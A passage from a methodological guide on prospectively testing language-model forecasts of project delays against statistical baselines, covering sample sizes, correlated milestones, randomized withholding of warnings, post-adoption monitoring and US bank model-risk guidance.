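
### Freeze the records

On each forecast date, a script should save a copy of everything the forecaster may use, including written updates and wiki pages, in a place where nobody can edit it. These copies make it easy to check that neither the model nor the baseline used information from after that date. They also let the organization later test another method on the same information.

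### Choose the baselines before seeing results

An evaluator who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can make a model look good by picking a weak one, or bad by picking the best of twenty. One main baseline for each kind of forecast, chosen before the test, is enough.

| Forecast | Main baseline |
|---|---|
| Whether a project finishes on time | Past on-time share for projects with the same rating |
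| Completion date | Official date plus the median past slip |
| Weekly or daily counts | The best numerical method on earlier data, with known events added |
| Effect of a planned change | Average effect of similar past changes, with a range from periods without a change |

To choose a numerical method for counts, the organization can test the options as Jerome and Simon tested theirs. They kept the last fifth of each series for testing, forecast up to five separate stretches of it, each from the data before that stretch, and averaged the errors. The organization has to make this choice using only data from before the prospective test begins.

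The written plan should also state the smallest gain worth having, the number of cases and how to handle missing forecasts. Six of Fezzi's 7,068 calls to DeepSeek never returned an answer because the model's reasoning ran past its length limit. Substituting the baseline's forecast for each missing one means both methods are scored on the same cases.

### Back-test only on outcomes after the training cutoff

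A back-test should include only outcomes that nobody could have known before the model's training cutoff. A record can change long after its outcome could have been known. In Fezzi's main test set, 65 trials first showed a final status on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff, but 46 of them had already posted their results. Fezzi therefore also defined a stricter set, which excluded trials that had finished collecting their main data more than six months before the cutoff.

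Published cutoffs can also be vague or missing. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash but notes that the model's knowledge of some subjects may stop at January 2025. DeepSeek states no cutoff for V4.1 Flash. When a developer gives no date, it is safer to count only outcomes from after the model's release.

These rules may leave a few dozen cases, which are enough to catch gross faults, such as answering 0 or 100 to most questions or reporting confidence in "no" when the prompt asks for the probability of "yes". The organization can use the same cases to choose a prompt and settings. It then has to keep the prompt and settings fixed, because the best of ten prompts will look better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

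### Log forecasts without acting on them

In the next stage, the model and the baseline forecast every case on schedule, but nobody who works on the projects sees the forecasts. Otherwise managers may act on them and change the outcomes used to test them, and staff may change what they write in their updates.

Fezzi's log is a good pattern to follow. It holds every reply in full, any reasoning text, the token count, the request identifiers and the model version that the provider reported. An organization should also log the baseline's forecast and a reference to the saved records.

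Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator makes the same paired comparison as in the milestone example. Li and colleagues note that comparing a model with the base rate shows whether the model adds predictive information, while comparing it with another model shows whether switching would improve the score. The comparison with the baseline should come first, because the better of two models may still score worse than the baseline.

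The bootstrap test in *AIA Forecaster* doesn't account for a model giving different answers to the same prompt. An organization that plans to use the average of five runs should therefore log and score that average.

The organization should also fix the test's end date in advance. Someone who checks the results ten times during the test, and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, has about a 19% chance of declaring a difference where none exists.

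### How many cases are enough?

The number of independent cases needed to detect a gain is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

where d is the smallest gain in Brier score worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good forecasters. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size d if it is real. For a gain of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15,

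n = 7.84 × 0.0225 ÷ 0.0004 = 441

A gain of 0.02 in Brier score is worth having, because if 70% of projects finish on time, it is a skill score of nearly 10% against the base rate. Detecting it takes about 348 cases in a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The earlier estimates of how many milestones a project office would need also assumed a one-sided test. A two-sided test needs about 441 cases, and halving the gain to 0.01 quadruples that to 1,764.

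The value of 0.15 is an assumption that each organization should replace with a figure from its own log. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* reports standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.17 for three models' Brier scores on 100 public questions. If a baseline's scores vary as much and have a correlation of 0.6 with the model's, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.16. In the milestone example, where the model's forecasts were often far from the base rate, the standard deviation of the differences was 0.23. Using 0.23 instead of 0.15 would raise the requirement from 441 cases to about 1,040.

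The table shows what a team that finishes 60 independent projects a year could learn, again with a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Cases | Years | 95% interval around the measured gain | Gain detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | ±0.038 | 0.054 | 18% |
| 180 | 3 | ±0.022 | 0.031 | 43% |
| 300 | 5 | ±0.017 | 0.024 | 64% |
| 441 | 7.4 | ±0.014 | 0.020 | 80% |

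With one year of data, the team could detect a model that is much worse than the baseline, or one that is better by at least 0.054, a skill of about 26% at a 70% on-time rate. It couldn't reliably confirm a gain of 0.02. A model with a true gain of 0.02 would look worse than the baseline about 15% of the time, and if it did pass the test, its measured gain would be at least 0.038, nearly twice the true one. A small team that adopts a model because of one impressive year should therefore expect a smaller gain afterwards.

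Finer comparisons need far more data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting gains of 0.003 to 0.008 over the market consensus forecast would take about 2,200 to 15,500 predictions. A project office can't realistically rank several good models, so it can reasonably choose among them on price.

A team can learn more from each project by forecasting how late it will be, because a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish a project that is two days late from one that is two years late. Teams that share a process can also pool their cases.

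### Can small milestones replace finished projects?

The 60 projects may have eight milestones each, which gives 480 outcomes a year and apparently solves the problem. But milestones in the same project are not independent. If r is the correlation between the gains on two milestones in the same project and m is the number of milestones per project,

effective cases = total milestones ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

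| Correlation within a project | Effective cases from 480 milestones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 480 |
| 0.05 | 356 |
| 0.1 | 282 |
| 0.3 | 155 |
| 1 | 60 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the milestones still provide more than twice as many effective cases as the 60 projects alone. But adding more milestones per project could never give this team more than 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 effective cases. If the correlation is above 0.14, the team can't reach 441, however finely it divides its work. A hiring freeze that delays every project at once reduces the number further, and the formula doesn't account for this.

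Ignoring the correlation can make a model look better than the baseline when it isn't. If the evaluator treats the 480 milestones as independent when the correlation is 0.3, the test will show a "significant" difference between two equally good forecasters about 27% of the time instead of 5%.

The bootstrap can measure how much correlation within projects reduces the effective sample size. If resampling whole projects gives a standard error 1.5 times as large as resampling single milestones, the 480 milestones provide about as much information as 480 ÷ 1.5² = 213 independent cases. Monthly forecasts of the same project should also be resampled together, because twelve forecasts of one completion date share a single outcome.

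Small milestones can also be too easy to predict. If teams meet 95% of them, a model would have to remove 42% of a constant forecast's error to gain 0.02. A model may also predict next month's tasks well from last week's updates but predict the whole project's finish date poorly. Milestones are therefore most useful for catching a bad model within weeks.

### Which forecast should the organization use?

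Under the rule below, the prospective test can lead to one of three decisions, depending on how the measured gain and its 95% interval compare with the smallest worthwhile gain, which the organization fixed in advance.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The measured gain is below the smallest worthwhile gain | Use the baseline |
| The measured gain is above it, but the interval extends below it | Use the model as a bounded adjustment to the baseline |
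| The whole interval is above it | Use the model alone |

A bounded adjustment moves the baseline toward the model's forecast by no more than a fixed amount. With a limit of 10 percentage points and a baseline of 70%, a model forecast of 66% stays at 66%, and one of 95% becomes 80%. For counts, the limit could be a percentage. A program could enforce the limit, much as the Trip.com system rejects edits outside the forecast period. The evaluator can calculate the bounded forecasts from the log without running the model again. If they did no better than the baseline, the organization should keep the baseline. If they did better than the model alone, it should use them even if the model qualifies for use on its own.

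Limiting the model to moving the baseline's forecast by at most 10 points makes it reasonable to act on weak evidence. If the smallest worthwhile gain is 0.01 and the team has 60 cases, a model with a true gain of 0.02 has about a 70% chance of showing a measured gain above 0.01, but a useless model has about a 30% chance of doing the same. If the baseline correctly forecasts 70% and a useless model forecasts 95%, using the model's forecast alone adds 0.0625 to the expected Brier score. With the limit, the forecast rises only to 80%, which adds 0.01.

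The smallest worthwhile gain depends on what the forecasts cost and what they change. Xu and colleagues mention a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, eight of them on agents. None of those eight reported what the agents cost to run, so an organization has to measure its own costs, including the time staff spend checking forecasts.

Forecasts with a better Brier score save money only if they change decisions. Suppose that 18 of 60 projects would be late without help, each late project costs $50,000, and a recovery team always prevents the delay. A model sorts the projects into 30 risky ones, of which 15 would be late, and 30 safe ones, of which 3 would be late. Its Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for forecasting the 30% base rate for every project.

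| Cost of a recovery team | Best policy with the base rate | Best policy with the model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | Send one to every project: $120,000 | Send one to every project: $120,000 | $0 |
| $10,000 | Send one to every project: $600,000 | Send one to the 30 risky projects: $450,000 | $150,000 |
| $40,000 | Send none: $900,000 | Send none: $900,000 | $0 |

Sending a team saves money on average when the chance of a delay is higher than the team's cost divided by the delay's cost. The model's two groups have delay rates of 10% and 50%, so the model saves money only when that ratio is between those rates. Even then, the model must cost less than it saves, so if a team costs $10,000, the organization could spend up to $150,000 a year on the model.

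The two kinds of error also cost different amounts. An unnecessary team wastes $10,000, while a missed delay costs $40,000 more than preventing it would have. The Brier score doesn't reflect this difference, so the organization should also calculate what acting on each method's forecasts would have cost over the logged cases. With few cases, a single missed delay can make up most of that total, so it helps to look at both measures.

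### What if a warning prevents the event?

Once managers see the forecasts, their response can make an accurate warning look wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives 40 projects an 80% chance of being late. If managers act on the warnings and rescue half of the 32 projects that would have been late, only 16 are late.

| | Managers don't see the warnings | Managers act on the warnings |
|---|---|---|
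| Late projects out of 40 | 32 | 16 |
| Model's Brier score (forecast 80%) | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Base rate's Brier score (forecast 30%) | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The model was far better than the base rate, but it looks far worse after managers acted on its warnings and prevented delays. Recalibrating it on these outcomes would lower its forecasts for such projects to about 40%. Managers might then stop intervening, and the delays would return. Acting on a forecast can also make it look better than it was. If directors withdraw funding from a project because a model gave it little chance of success, the project will probably fail and the forecast will look accurate.

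Xu and colleagues list feedback between deployed forecasts and outcomes as an area that still needs methods. An organization can deal with much of the problem by holding back some forecasts at random:

1. The model forecasts every project, and the system logs the forecasts.
2. For each project, a random draw decides whether the managers see the forecast. The draw should cover reassuring forecasts as well, since a manager who reads "95% likely to finish" may stop checking.
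3. Projects without a visible forecast get the usual management.
4. The evaluator measures accuracy on the held-back projects only, and compares outcomes in the two groups to see whether showing the forecasts helped.

If the system shows 20 of the 40 warnings and holds back the other 20, 8 projects in the first group and 16 in the second are expected to be late. With that result, 80% of the held-back projects would be late, as the model forecast, and the warnings would have reduced the late share by 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 68 points.

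Managers who see a warning about one project may start checking their others, which makes the two groups more alike. Randomly selecting managers instead of projects avoids this but leaves fewer independent cases. The share to hold back depends on the number of cases. A service desk with 10,000 tickets a year can hold back 5% and have 500 cases. A team with 60 projects would get only three, so it is better off with a long silent test before adoption.

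Withholding a warning about safety or a large financial loss would be wrong, so the organization can show every such forecast above a set level of risk and randomize whether to show those below it. This measures the model's accuracy on moderate risks, but the organization has to rely on the silent test for severe ones.

### What should the organization monitor after adoption?

Practice in this area is still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, unrelated to Britain's NISTA), covers three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring AI systems after release, and wanted performance baselines with set deviations that would trigger a review.

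The organization should therefore keep running the baseline beside the model and repeat the same paired comparison every quarter. A team with 60 cases a year would struggle to notice within a year that the model had lost its whole gain of 0.02, because the interval around a year's result is ±0.038. Rao and colleagues also point out that the true outcomes often arrive late or not at all.

Some problems show up sooner in the inputs and forecasts. Warning signs include a field that staff have stopped filling in, a sudden rise in the share of forecasts above 90%, or an average forecast that has moved away from the base rate. Each is a reason to investigate, though none proves that the model has become worse.

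A provider can also change the model on its own. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026, Google's system answered with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some providers offer dated versions, such as the April 2026 release of GPT-5.5 that Fezzi used, and an organization should request one where it can. It should also compare the version named in each reply with the version it tested.

Rerunning a fixed set of old prompts every week can detect model changes that the version name doesn't show. Suppose the organization keeps 50 prompts, and the model's answers to the same prompt normally vary with a standard deviation of two points. If the model hasn't changed between two runs, the average of all 50 answers should move by less than about one point, and individual answers should move by about 2.3 points on average, up or down. Much larger changes in either figure mean that something is different.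 Both are worth tracking, because an update that raises half the answers and lowers the other half by the same amount would affect only the second.

Each new model version needs a new test. An old back-test may no longer be valid, because the new model usually has a later training cutoff and its training data may include outcomes that the old model couldn't have seen. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 5.5 would have cut Fezzi's unseen trials from 136 to 43. One solution is to run the new version alongside the old one for a test period, without relying on its forecasts, and to return to the statistical baseline if the provider withdraws the old version before the test ends.

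Participants in the workshops were also unsure what to do after an alarm. A simple response is to return to the baseline, which can be done the same day. The organization should write down in advance which results would prompt the switch.

### What does official guidance ask for?

The most detailed official guidance on testing forecasting models comes from US bank supervisors. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other agencies, replaced SR 11-7, the supervisors' guidance since 2011. A validation plan that cites SR 11-7 refers to withdrawn guidance.

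The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act on unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. A bank that forecasts call volumes with ARIMA or a boosted tree can use the guidance directly. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic, such as a base rate in a spreadsheet, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, including language models, as too new and fast-changing.

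Its principles still fit the procedure above well. They include testing a model on data from after its development period, comparing outputs with real outcomes, and benchmarking against other models. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs to start earlier, the guidance suggests limits on use or closer monitoring, which is similar to a bounded adjustment. It also calls for review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. It recommends that banks validate vendor models and keep checking their results, even when they can't see the code. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds.

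The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeated the exclusion in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. On 4 November, the OCC partly addressed this exclusion with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners that covers generative and agentic systems. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean what earlier documents called artificial intelligence.

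Controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text (OCC, 2026). By the same reasoning, a forecast that triggers a budget cut needs more testing than one that a planner reads and may ignore.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt their validation to systems that give varying answers or that a vendor updates continuously. They may also reassess a system after a material change and monitor rare, harmful failures as well as average performance. The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks.

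State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published a separate set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, September 2026).

NIST's work applies to any organization, but it is voluntary and partly unfinished. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of practices for benchmark tests of language models, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST released as a draft in August, describes a four-stage method that organizations can use to design their own assessments, starting from their objectives. Comments on that draft closed on 6 October.
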